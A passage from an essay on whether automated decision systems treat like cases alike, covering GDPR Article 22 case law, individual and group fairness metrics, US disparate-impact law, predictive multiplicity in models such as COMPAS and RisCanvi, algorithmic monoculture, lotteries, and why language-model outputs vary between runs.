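European data protection law gives people a more direct way to challenge a decision that software makes alone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

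Companies can try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having one company produce a score and another act on it. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a German lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant would have little protection, because the agency could deny having made a decision and the lender might not know how the agency had calculated the score. A home-care agency could face the same argument if an official approved whatever number of hours a contractor's software produced.

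In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check suggested that she could not afford it. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the company claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court would have to weigh its interests against hers. For the man in the home-care case, a useful explanation might be that a higher score for night-time needs would have given him ten more hours.

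In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The proposal would clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in early 2026, goes further by replacing the general prohibition with permission subject to safeguards. People must be able to learn about a significant automated decision, comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so those limits would cover most home-care formulas.

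None of this requires the human who intervenes to change the decision, or to treat the next complainant the same way.

### Exceptions for people who ask

Officials who can make exceptions can also make them for their friends, or for whoever complains most persistently. Exceptions can favour some people even without corruption, as in *Gallaher*, where TM Retail got its money back because it asked a question and an official gave it an answer that nobody gave the other companies. In *British Oxygen*, Viscount Dilhorne saw a similar danger in the company's argument that its cylinders deserved a grant because it bought so many. A small firm buying a few of the same cylinders would still have got nothing. The officials who ended the American humanities grants also made exceptions, and the agency's chairman could not explain one of them.

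This is a serious objection to letting caseworkers make exceptions as they see fit. It is a weaker objection to a duty to listen, because an agency can hear a request, record its reasons and then apply the same exception to everyone it fits. Suppose 1,000 people receiving home care need someone to turn them over at night, and 100 of them write to say so. If the agency gives more hours only to those 100, it favours people who are good at writing letters or have relatives to do it for them. It could instead add a question about night-time care to the form and reassess all 1,000. With a fixed budget, the extra hours would come from other people's care, so those people should have a chance to object before the agency changes the formula.

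## Is a rule fair if it treats similar people similarly?

An agency that reassesses everyone who needs to be turned in bed at night, not only those who wrote in, is trying to treat like cases alike. Computer scientists have turned that principle into conditions that anyone with the data can check. An operator who meets these conditions can claim more than that it used the same software for everyone.

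### Two ways to measure it

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start with a measure of how far apart any two people are for the task at hand, running from 0 to 1. A lender might compare how likely they are to repay. The decision rule *M* gives each person a chance of each outcome, and it is individually fair if, for every pair of people *x* and *y*,

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*).

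Here *d* is the distance between the people and *D* is the distance between their outcomes. If the only outcomes are approval and refusal, *D* can be the difference between their chances of approval. If two applicants are 0.04 apart, their chances may then differ by at most 4 percentage points.

*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) gives an example of a violation of this condition. Two college applicants have similar grades and test scores, but one comes from a poorer family. The college considers wealth irrelevant, so it rates them as only 0.01 apart. A model trained on past admissions gives the richer applicant a 90% chance of a place and the poorer one 70%, a gap of 0.2, which is twenty times what the condition allows.

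Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, use a rougher test. Their consistency score compares each person's outcome with the outcomes of the people whose records are most similar. With one neighbour for each of *N* people, it is

1 − (1/*N*) × (the sum of the gaps between each person's outcome and their nearest neighbour's).

A score of 1 means that everybody got the same outcome as their nearest neighbour.

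Suppose six people apply for a loan, and the lender gives each a repayment score out of 100. The distance between two applicants is the difference in their scores divided by 100. The table shows each applicant's chance of approval under four rules.

| Applicant (score) | Approve at 60 or above | Approve at 70 or above | Lottery weighted by score | Refuse everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne (90) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
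| Bill (85) | 100% | 100% | 85% | 0% |
| Carol (62) | 100% | 0% | 62% | 0% |
| Dan (58) | 0% | 0% | 58% | 0% |
| Ed (30) | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Fran (20) | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Individually fair? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Consistency score | 0.67 | 1 | 0.94 | 1 |

With the cut-off at 60, Carol gets a loan and Dan doesn't, although they are only 0.04 apart. Most cut-offs fail the condition because there are usually people just above and just below them. Fleisher cites critics who point out that such a strict reading of "treat like cases alike" would forbid a minimum driving age. Missouri's 18-point threshold for home care would fail too. An agency could solve that problem by tapering the hours of care, but it can't grant part of a driving licence.

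Moving the cut-off to 70 raises the consistency score from 0.67 to 1, but the only outcome it changes is that Carol loses her loan. The rule still isn't individually fair, because Bill is certain to get a loan and Carol is certain not to, even though they are only 0.23 apart. The consistency score doesn't reflect this because neither is the other's nearest neighbour.

A rule that refuses everyone passes both tests, because all the gaps between outcomes are zero. Dwork and colleagues knew that giving everyone the same chances always satisfies their condition. They expect the operator to choose, from all the rules that satisfy it, the one that minimizes the operator's losses. A bank has good reason not to refuse everyone, since it would earn no interest. But for a home-care agency that cares only about its budget, the cheapest rule gives nobody any hours, and that rule also satisfies the condition.

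### Can similar treatment define fairness?

Fleisher argues that treating similar people similarly is not enough for fairness. One of his examples is a college that rejects every applicant. In another, a tool for predicting reoffending treats similar people similarly, but its designers then raise everyone's risk score by the same large amount for no reason. The tool still treats similar people similarly, yet everyone it scores has reason to complain.

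A defender might reply that these rules are unjust or bad, which is different from being unfair. Fleisher answers that nobody would be tempted to correct a rejected applicant who called the college unfair. Many accounts of fairness also require that the treatment be justifiable to the people who receive it. The dispute is partly about the word "unfair", and calling the college unjust instead would do little to defend it.

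The measure of similarity already contains the moral judgments it was meant to replace. Fleisher compares two colleges whose models both take race into account. One model has learned to prefer white applicants, who do better at that college partly because racism there holds Black students back. The other has learned from a college that adds points to Black applicants' test scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. For each college, someone could write a similarity measure under which the model treats similar applicants similarly. The measure for the second college might treat a white applicant with 1400 points and a Black applicant with 1250 as nearly alike. Whether that is fair depends on a judgment about race and opportunity made before similarity is calculated. Westen made much the same complaint about equality in general.

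Defenders can accept this and still find the condition useful. Once people have made their judgments, they can combine them in the measure and use the condition to find cases that violate them. Fleisher thinks this reply is promising, though it means giving up the claim to have defined fairness. Dwork and colleagues want the measure to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights group might propose it. If the agency in the home-care case had to publish how far apart it places someone who needs turning at night and someone who doesn't, the man could see that the distance was zero and object.

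Because good measures of similarity are hard to write down, some researchers try to learn them by asking people which pairs of cases are similar. They hope individual errors will average out. Suppose two applicants are really 0.10 apart, and 100 people judge the distance, each with a random error of about 0.20. Their average will typically be off by only about 0.02. But if they also share a prejudice that adds 0.15 to the distance, the average will be around 0.25 no matter how many people the researchers ask. Fleisher worries about this kind of shared bias, which people may not know they have. The best available remedy is to also compare results across groups, since a bias that is invisible in any one pair may show up in the totals.

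Fleisher's last objection is that some values have no common scale. Bridget and Claire apply to a college with the same grades and a test score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for a charity and Claire has won science competitions, and the committee can't choose between them. Claire retakes the test and gets 1320, but the committee still can't choose. If the committee's indecision means that the two are equally far from an ideal applicant, Claire was as far away as Bridget both before and after the second test. But her application improved, so she must also have moved closer to the ideal, and no set of distances can meet both conditions.

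A defender could rank people only where the comparison is clear. Fleisher notes that a ranking would give weaker protection, because it doesn't show how large a difference is. A defender could also deny that indecision means equal distance, since the committee may simply be unsure. The college still has to admit somebody, and it can decide how much a science prize counts against a year of charity work. It should then defend that weighting as a policy rather than present it as a discovery about how similar Bridget and Claire are.

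### When equal scores describe unequal situations

*Proceed with Caution* (Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach, 2021) argues that even an accurate model can be wrong about which people are similar. It imagines a mortgage lender whose model predicts defaults reliably and treats applicants with equal risk equally. Four of the applicants are poor risks. One is a single mother whose career has gaps because she could not find affordable childcare. Two are a couple in a neighbourhood where lenders used to refuse loans on racial grounds and schools are still underfunded. The fourth has had no comparable disadvantage.

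The model treats all four alike. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think this violates their *Like Cases Maxim*, which says that people in morally equivalent situations should receive the same treatment. They think fair procedure also requires recognising when injustice has made two situations different. The lender would reply that only risk matters for a loan. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach would answer that deciding this is itself a moral choice, which a lender can't avoid by pointing to the model's accuracy.

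The lender also cannot solve this problem by hiding race from the model. Neighbourhoods that lenders once avoided are often hotter because they have more pavement and fewer trees, so even the average temperature of an applicant's neighbourhood can carry information about race.

To test the argument, suppose a bank lends $10,000 for a year at 10% interest and loses the whole sum if the borrower defaults. Two applicants each have a 20% risk of default. One is the single mother. The other is a well-paid man who has twice borrowed money for holidays and not repaid it. On each loan the bank would expect to make

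80% × $1,000 − 20% × $10,000 = −$1,200.

The two applicants differ in a way that matters. He could have repaid his debts, while she is at a disadvantage because of a shortage of childcare. But that doesn't mean the bank should lend to her. One in five borrowers like her would default and be worse off for it, and somebody would have to cover the $1,200.

The cause of her risk matters more if it shows that the prediction is out of date. Suppose she has a nursery place from next month, which cuts her real risk to 5%. The bank would then expect to make $450 by lending to her, so refusing her would be a mistake even by its own standard. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach similarly recommend that people who rely on scores look for more information before trusting an uncertain one. Their argument is stronger against a public agency than against a bank, because public agencies are often funded to relieve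 disadvantage.

### One rule and two groups

Comparing groups can reveal burdens that are hard to see in any single case. Suppose a bank rates 1,000 applicants from the north of a city and 1,000 from the south, then approves everyone it rates low-risk and refuses everyone it rates high-risk.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 650 |
| Approved | 800 | 500 |
| Approved applicants who repay | 720 (90%) | 450 (90%) |
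| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | 120 of 200 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| Reliable borrowers refused | 80 of 800 (10%) | 200 of 650 (31%) |

The bank used one rule, and its ratings mean the same thing in both places, yet reliable borrowers from the south are three times as likely to be refused. Another equally accurate model might have approved some of them. The dispute over COMPAS had the same structure. The news website ProPublica reported in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were far more likely than white ones to have been rated high-risk. The tool's defenders replied that people with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race.

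According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, computer scientists then showed that an imperfect tool generally cannot satisfy both sides if the groups reoffend at different rates. The bank's numbers show why. Let *p* be the share of a group that would default, *v* the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, and *c* the share of defaulters whom the bank refuses. The share of reliable borrowers it refuses must then be

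*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*.

For the north this is 0.20/0.80 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.60, or 10%. In the south *p* is 0.35 and *c* is about 0.86, which gives 31%. Even if the bank made *v* and *c* equal in both places, the results would still differ because *p* differs. The conflict disappears only if default rates are the same or the bank never refuses a reliable borrower.

The bank could aim for equal approval rates instead. To approve 800 people from the south, it would have to lend to 300 whom it rates high-risk, and about 180 of them would default. Equal rates can also conceal bad faith. Dwork and colleagues describe an operator who deliberately picks unqualified members of a group and later cites their failures as a reason to exclude the group. Checking for individual fairness would help, because it would reveal the qualified people whom the operator passed over.

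Philosophers disagree about which measure matters. According to the Stanford entry, Brian Hedden thinks that fairness requires only one of the proposed statistical measures, which is that a score mean the same thing for each group. Deborah Hellman treats a different balance of errors between groups as a sign of possible unfairness but not as proof. Fairness also depends heavily on what happens to the people a tool flags. If a high-risk rating led to free debt advice instead of a refusal, the reliable borrowers in the south would have much less reason to complain.

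### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American discrimination law distinguishes two kinds of claim. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a trait such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means using a rule that doesn't mention the trait but disproportionately harms people who have it, without a good enough reason. An operator who applied one rule to everyone without malice has a fairly good defense against a claim of disparate treatment, but this hardly helps against a claim of disparate impact.

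The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had kept Black workers at a North Carolina power station in its lowest-paid department. On the day in 1965 when the federal ban on job discrimination took effect, it began requiring new employees in the other departments to pass two aptitude tests as well as have a high-school education. Everyone faced the same requirements, but in the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White workers hired earlier without diplomas were doing the same jobs well.

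In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the company, although the lower courts had found no intention to discriminate. Chief Justice Burger held that good intentions do not make a practice lawful if it shuts out Black applicants and is unrelated to how well people do the job. In 1991, Congress wrote this doctrine, known as disparate impact, into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment.

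*DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes how employment disparate impact cases have worked. The plaintiff must first show that a specific policy causes a significant statistical disparity. The employer can then show that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. If the employer shows this, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

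Suppose the table described white and Black job applicants instead of borrowers from the north and south, and the rating came from a hiring test. The employer accepts 80% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants. The second rate is 62.5% of the first, and federal guidelines have long used a ratio below 80% as a rule of thumb for spotting a possible problem. But the test predicts success equally well for both groups, so the employer might well win. It would then lose only if the plaintiff could find an alternative, such as a practical exercise, that picked equally good workers and rejected fewer Black applicants. The doctrine therefore doesn't require equal results, but the employer must justify the content of its rule and can't do so just by showing that it applies the rule to everyone.

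The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection is narrower because it forbids only intentional discrimination. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that preferred veterans for government jobs, although more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. The legislators knew whom the law would exclude, but the Court held that this was not enough unless they chose the law partly because it would harm women. Lack of intent to harm is therefore a better defence to a constitutional discrimination claim than to many tort claims, where knowing that harm would follow can be enough for liability.

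### Where disparate impact stands in late 2026

In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump directed federal agencies to make enforcing disparate-impact liability a low priority, with the aim of eliminating it as far as possible. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, went further and concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination, are unconstitutional, Knappenberger reports. In the Office's view, disparate-impact law should apply only to practices that suggest "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination".

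Other agencies have also retreated from disparate impact. The Education Department dropped its rule in July and will now treat a school policy as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission will no longer bring disparate impact cases. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

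Title VII remains law. The Office's opinion does not bind judges, workers can still sue their employers, and some states have their own disparate-impact laws.

The main argument against the doctrine is that it pushes employers towards the discrimination it is meant to prevent. An employer who fears a lawsuit over statistical disparities may adjust its hiring to reduce them. New Haven did something like this when it discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that discarding the results was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The Office also objects that employers may have to answer for disparities they did not cause. It would require plaintiffs to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and to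 identify an alternative that serves the employer equally well.

Supporters can answer that an intent requirement would leave rules like Duke Power's in place. The company's rules preserved much of the old segregation without helping it find better workers, but nobody could prove a bad motive. This argument is stronger for learned models. Amazon's engineers tried to remove their hiring model's bias against women, so a court that looked only for intent to discriminate might have found none.

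The risk of quotas is a good reason to let employers keep tests that predict performance, and the three-step procedure already lets them. It is a weaker reason to adopt the Office's proposal that an employer need only show a practice to be rational, convenient or helpful. The 1991 statute requires "business necessity", and a test can be convenient without being necessary.

The Supreme Court may soon say more, because in October 2026 it agreed to hear a case about four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). Pupils enter a lottery if they do well enough on standardised tests, but those from more affluent schools, where Asian American pupils are concentrated, need higher scores. A parents' group says the district designed this race-neutral policy to admit more Black and Latino pupils at the expense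 of Asian American pupils. The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American pupils were not underrepresented relative to their share of applicants.

The justices will decide whether people who claim that a neutral policy targets them must show disproportionate harm to prove intent. They can do that without ruling on disparate-impact liability, but Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the case could also affect employment law. A ruling for the parents could increase the legal risk for an employer who replaces one neutral test with another because the first rejected too many Black applicants. Rejected white applicants might cite that reason as evidence of discriminatory intent, even if the new test accepted white applicants at a higher rate than any other group.

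## What if an equally accurate model would have decided otherwise?

The bank that refused 200 reliable borrowers from the south of the city might say that no available model was more accurate than its own. One of the 200 could reply, without contradicting the bank, that an equally accurate model would have approved her.

Suppose the bank tests two yes-or-no models on 1,000 past borrowers, and each is wrong about 100 of them. If they are wrong about the same 100 people, they give everybody the same answer. If they have no errors in common, they give different answers for 200 people. In general, the number of people who get different answers is

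2 × (100 − the number both models get wrong).

Suppose a bank can choose between two models that each decide 1,000 loan applications with 90% accuracy, so each is wrong about 100 people. If both are wrong about the same 40 people, they disagree about 120 others, whose loans depend on which model the bank picks. Researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) measured it on the COMPAS data about reoffending, using models whose error rates were within one percentage point of the best. Swapping one model for another could change the prediction for up to 17% of people, and 44% of people would get a different prediction from at least one of the models.

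Some of the differences come from chance. Training usually involves random numbers, which engineers generate from a starting number called a *seed*. They seldom have any reason to prefer one seed to another. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on the subject and separates arbitrary choices like this from intentional and conventional ones. An engineer might intentionally pick a simpler model so that people can understand it, or follow convention by using a popular method without checking that it suits the task.

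Choices about the data, such as how engineers fill in missing entries, also affect how many people get conflicting predictions from equally accurate models. *Data as a Lever* (Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi, 2026) found that in one income-prediction dataset, the way missing entries were filled in could alone move that share from 14% to 24%.

The borrower would not notice any of this. Once the bank has frozen its model, she can apply ten times with the same details and be refused every time. The bank can truthfully say that it applies one rule to everyone. But if an engineer had set the random seed to 43 instead of 42, the rule might have been slightly different and she might have got her loan. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) borrows the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for this situation.

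### Retraining the model 101 times

A bank with only one model can't tell which of its decisions were close to chance. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, found out by training many models in the same way, each on a different random resample of the same data. They then calculated each person's *self-consistency*, which is the chance that two of these models, picked at random, give that person the same answer. If *a* out of *B* models say yes and *b* say no, it is

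1 − 2*ab* / (*B*(*B* − 1)).

With 101 models, the score is 1 if they all agree, 0.82 if they split 91 to 10, and about 0.5 if they split 51 to 50. In the last case, a model picked at random is almost equally likely to decide either way.

On the COMPAS data, about half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. Nearly a quarter were at about 0.5. On average, the models' error rates differed little between racial groups, so an auditor who compared only those rates would have missed the disagreement. The models agreed more often on a dataset on income, where most people had a self-consistency above 0.9. Self-consistency does not measure accuracy, since all 101 models may be wrong about the same person.

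Cooper and colleagues propose combining the models and making no prediction when they agree too little. With a minimum self-consistency of 0.75, the error rate on the income data was close to 40% for people left without a prediction and 8% for the rest, so the method mostly withholds predictions that were poor anyway. But somebody still has to decide those cases, which would be almost half the total on the COMPAS data. Handing them to judges would bring back the differences between judges that the software was supposed to remove.

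An operator could at least disclose that comparable models disagree. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel (2026) suggests that developers calculate a conflict ratio for each individual, and argues that this could help them comply with the EU AI Act's accuracy provisions. If a borrower learned that a third of comparable models would have approved her, she would have good reason to ask for a review.

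### A prison tool in Catalonia

Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. It combines 43 facts about a person, such as education and age at first offence, into a low, medium or high rating. Staff consider the rating in assessments that inform parole decisions. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) uses records of about 17,500 releases to build 78 alternative models with similar accuracy. Each model adds up points, and progress in rehabilitation can only lower the score.

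In theory, models disagree most when their errors are spread as evenly as possible across people, because few people are then misjudged by all of them. The study's ordinary scoring models were wrong about 35% of the time. For 78 models with that error rate, the study's formula gives a minimum chance of about 54% that two models agree about a random person. The actual chance was 91%. About 70% of people got the same prediction from every model, and most of the others were close to the cut-off.

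The models agreed this often even though they gave very different weights to the same facts. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have helped, because every model had to treat rehabilitation sensibly and have similar error rates across groups. The COMPAS models faced no such requirements, and Cooper and colleagues also used a different kind of model, so the two studies don't show that Catalan prisoners are easier to predict than American defendants. The amount of arbitrariness varied a great deal between the studies, so an operator has to measure it.

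When the models disagree about a person, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest of the 78 scores. They compare this to the legal principle of resolving doubt in the defendant's favour. An inmate rarely has the information to prove that an equally accurate model would have rated him lower, so the policy automatically gives him the lower score he would have won in a successful appeal.

They tested the policy on people released in 2019, of whom 29% later returned to prison for a new crime within five years. For every 1,000 such people, their error rates imply roughly these numbers of mistakes:

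| | RisCanvi | Ordinary new scoring model | Lowest of 78 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly predicted to reoffend | 37 | 305 | 197 |
| Reoffended despite a favourable prediction | 244 | 49 | 90 |

Compared with the ordinary new model, the policy wrongly predicts reoffending for 108 fewer people but misses 41 more people who do reoffend. Whether that is better depends on how much a wrongly delayed parole matters compared with a new crime, which accuracy figures don't measure. RisCanvi makes the fewest mistakes in the table, but only because it predicts that hardly anyone will reoffend and so misses most of those who do.

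Some of the policy's success may be specific to this test. Reoffenders made up about 55% of the training records, because nobody can confirm that a recently released person has stayed out of trouble for five years. Models trained on these records are likely to overpredict reoffending, and taking the lowest score partly corrects for that. The policy also becomes more lenient as the pool grows, since an extra model can lower someone's score but never raise it. A prison service would therefore have to fix the pool in advance and explain its size. It would then still be applying one rule to everyone, even though different inmates' scores would come from different models.

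When many good models are available, an operator also has less excuse for using one whose error rates differ widely between groups. RisCanvi's error rates differ between groups by as much as 15 percentage points, but Singh and Castillo found models whose largest gap was about 5 points. In an American disparate-impact case, a plaintiff could offer such a model as a less discriminatory alternative.

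### Two scores for the same college applicant

A change in a score may not change the decision if a person makes the final choice. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this at a highly selective American university in the 2022 admissions cycle. They built two models to predict who would be admitted, one trained on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years'. The models were about equally accurate, and each gave every applicant a score from 1 to 10.

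For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show the admissions officers, who didn't know which model it came from. Deliberately showing officers a worse score would have been unethical, but the researchers had no good reason to think either score was better. The scores differed for 14,305 applicants, or 73.2%.

Among those applicants, the chance of admission was about 4.4% when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. This difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.21), and it did not grow steadily as the gap between the two scores widened. The models' arbitrariness therefore does not seem to have affected the officers' decisions much.

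The study can rule out only effects larger than about one percentage point. With an admission rate of 4%, one point would be a quarter of an applicant's chances. Lee and colleagues also can't tell whether the officers discounted small differences sensibly or hardly looked at the scores. Applicants with higher scores got in more often, but they would have done so even if nobody had read the scores, because the models had learned to predict the university's own decisions.

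The university also told its officers to treat the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, and never used it as a cut-off. Other decision-makers may rely on scores more heavily. Lee and colleagues cite research on felony sentencing in Virginia, where higher risk scores led judges to impose longer sentences. An agency that wants to use human review as a safeguard could run the same experiment on its own staff.

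### The same mistake everywhere

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman doubt that a single arbitrary refusal wrongs the person refused. They are considering private lenders and employers, who are mostly free to choose their own criteria. Suppose a lender's model marks down everyone whose surname begins with Q because the three such borrowers in its data happened to default. The rule loses the lender good customers. But if a Ms Quinn complains that the rule is arbitrary, she is in effect telling the lender to pursue profits more efficiently, and Creel and Hellman don't think she has a right to that. She would have a valid complaint if the lender had used her race or had promised to judge her on other criteria, but then the wrong would be discrimination or a broken promise.

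This argument is persuasive for a lender with many competitors, but it doesn't excuse the home-care agency, which spends public money to meet people's needs and has a legal duty to act for good reasons.

Creel and Hellman reach a different conclusion when many firms use the same rule. Suppose ten employers each consider the same 1,000 qualified applicants, and each employer's software wrongly rejects 100 of them, for an average of one wrongful rejection per applicant. If the ten programs make independent mistakes, it is almost impossible for all ten to reject the same person. If the employers all use the same program, all ten wrongly reject the same 100 applicants, and the other 900 suffer no wrongful rejections. Consistency among the employers makes the outcome much worse for those 100 applicants.

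Creel and Hellman argue that shutting someone out of most jobs or loans needs a justification, because it severely limits the life that person can lead. An arbitrary rule provides no such justification. Even a rule that helps each firm pick good workers may not be justified if it does this much harm.

According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), over 60% of the Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used the same résumé-screening service. They may not all have used the same model, since a supplier can adapt its product to each customer. But rival products can also make similar mistakes if their developers used the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many equally accurate models exist, but that standard training often fails to produce varied ones unless developers aim for variety.

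Sharing an algorithm can also hurt the employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that when several firms adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can become worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what any one of them used before.

Raghavan has since defended shared algorithms in a paper with Hedden. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that sharing makes the same people more likely to be rejected everywhere, and find none of the objections decisive against shared algorithms in general. The ten-employer example does exaggerate the danger, because different programs rarely make independent mistakes. Suppose every program on the market misjudges the same 50 applicants because of gaps in their careers. Ten employers using different programs would then all reject at least those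 50, whereas a better shared program might wrongly reject only 30. So before breaking up a shared system, a regulator should find out whether the alternatives would reject different people.

The value of consistency may also depend on how many organisations are deciding. In *Data as a Lever*, Ganesh and colleagues summarise a proposal by Gur-Arieh and Lee. It favours consistency when there is one decision-maker or a question of fact, and diversity when there are several decision-makers or the question involves values. On this view, the home-care agency should keep to one model, but ten employers should not all use the same one.

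### Should borderline cases go to a lottery?

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, propose openly letting chance decide some cases. They rely on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a *claim*, a person's fairness-based reason to receive something. Suppose two patients need the only available kidney, and one has a 51% chance of surviving with it and the other 49%. If the hospital always chooses the patient more likely to survive, the second patient has no chance of getting the kidney, though his claim is almost as strong. Broome would hold a lottery that gives people with stronger claims better odds.

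Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery could let a very weak claim beat a very strong one. If one patient would die without a medicine and another would only lose a finger, it would be grossly unfair for the second to get it. Jain and colleagues therefore also propose a partial lottery. Suppose 1,000 unemployed people apply for 250 places on a training course, and a model ranks them by their risk of staying unemployed for at least a year. The top 125 get places automatically. The next 250 enter a weighted lottery for the other 125 places, and the remaining 625 applicants are excluded.

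Jain and colleagues tested a partial lottery on Swiss unemployment records. Without a lottery, about 63% of the people selected stayed unemployed for a year or more. The partial lottery reduced the model's success by only 0.8%, which is at most about two of the 250 places. They also tried a version that uses predictive multiplicity directly. They trained 11 models on different samples, gave places to everyone all 11 selected, and held a lottery for the rest in which a person's odds depended on how many models had selected them. With one type of model, this version reduced success by only 0.2%.

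A lottery is most useful when several organisations share a model. If ten employers used the same model, all ten would reject an applicant ranked just below the cut-off. If each employer gave her a 40% chance, the probability of ten rejections would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The employers would have to hold separate draws, because if the supplier drew once for all ten, the losers would again be rejected everywhere. The lottery would also reduce the chances of other applicants who would otherwise have been certain of a job.

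Someone who cares only about results will object to even a small loss of accuracy. Jain and colleagues answer that the loss may be illusory when the model can't really tell the candidates apart. That is a good answer for candidates at 51% and 49%, but it weakens as the lottery includes candidates further from the cut-off.

The public may not accept a lottery. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) surveyed lay people about what developers should do when several good models disagree. They strongly opposed both drawing lots and most operators' current practice of picking one model and ignoring the others. A lottery can be unpopular and still be fair, but an agency that adopted one would have to explain why a ranking based on tiny differences was no better.

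Jain and colleagues do not want lotteries in criminal justice, because defendants are not competing for a limited number of acquittals and each should be judged on the evidence. They also reject the idea that human inconsistency already provides enough randomness, because people's prejudices tend to concentrate bad outcomes on the same groups.

The home-care agency would not need a lottery, because it can taper its hours instead.

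## Do large language models decide like cases alike, and do people?

The bank's frozen scoring model refuses the same borrower every time she submits the same application. If the bank uses a large language model instead, it might refuse nine of ten identical applications and approve one, even though nobody has changed the model.

Some of this variation is deliberate. A language model writes its answer in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. At every step it calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same question should produce the same answer, but in practice the answers often differ.

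### Rounding and busy servers

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so they round as they add. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, 1,000 + 4 makes 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010:

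(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010

Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, takes eight numbers that should add up to zero and adds them in 10,000 random orders. This produces 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

According to Thinking Machines Lab, a language model's answers to the same prompt vary mainly because of changes in server traffic. A server processes customers' requests in groups called *batches*, which grow and shrink with traffic. The model performs a huge number of additions for each token, and the software divides them among the chip's processors differently for different batch sizes. This changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding. Rounding alone wouldn't make the answers vary, because a chip that repeats the same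 calculation on the same data normally gets exactly the same result.

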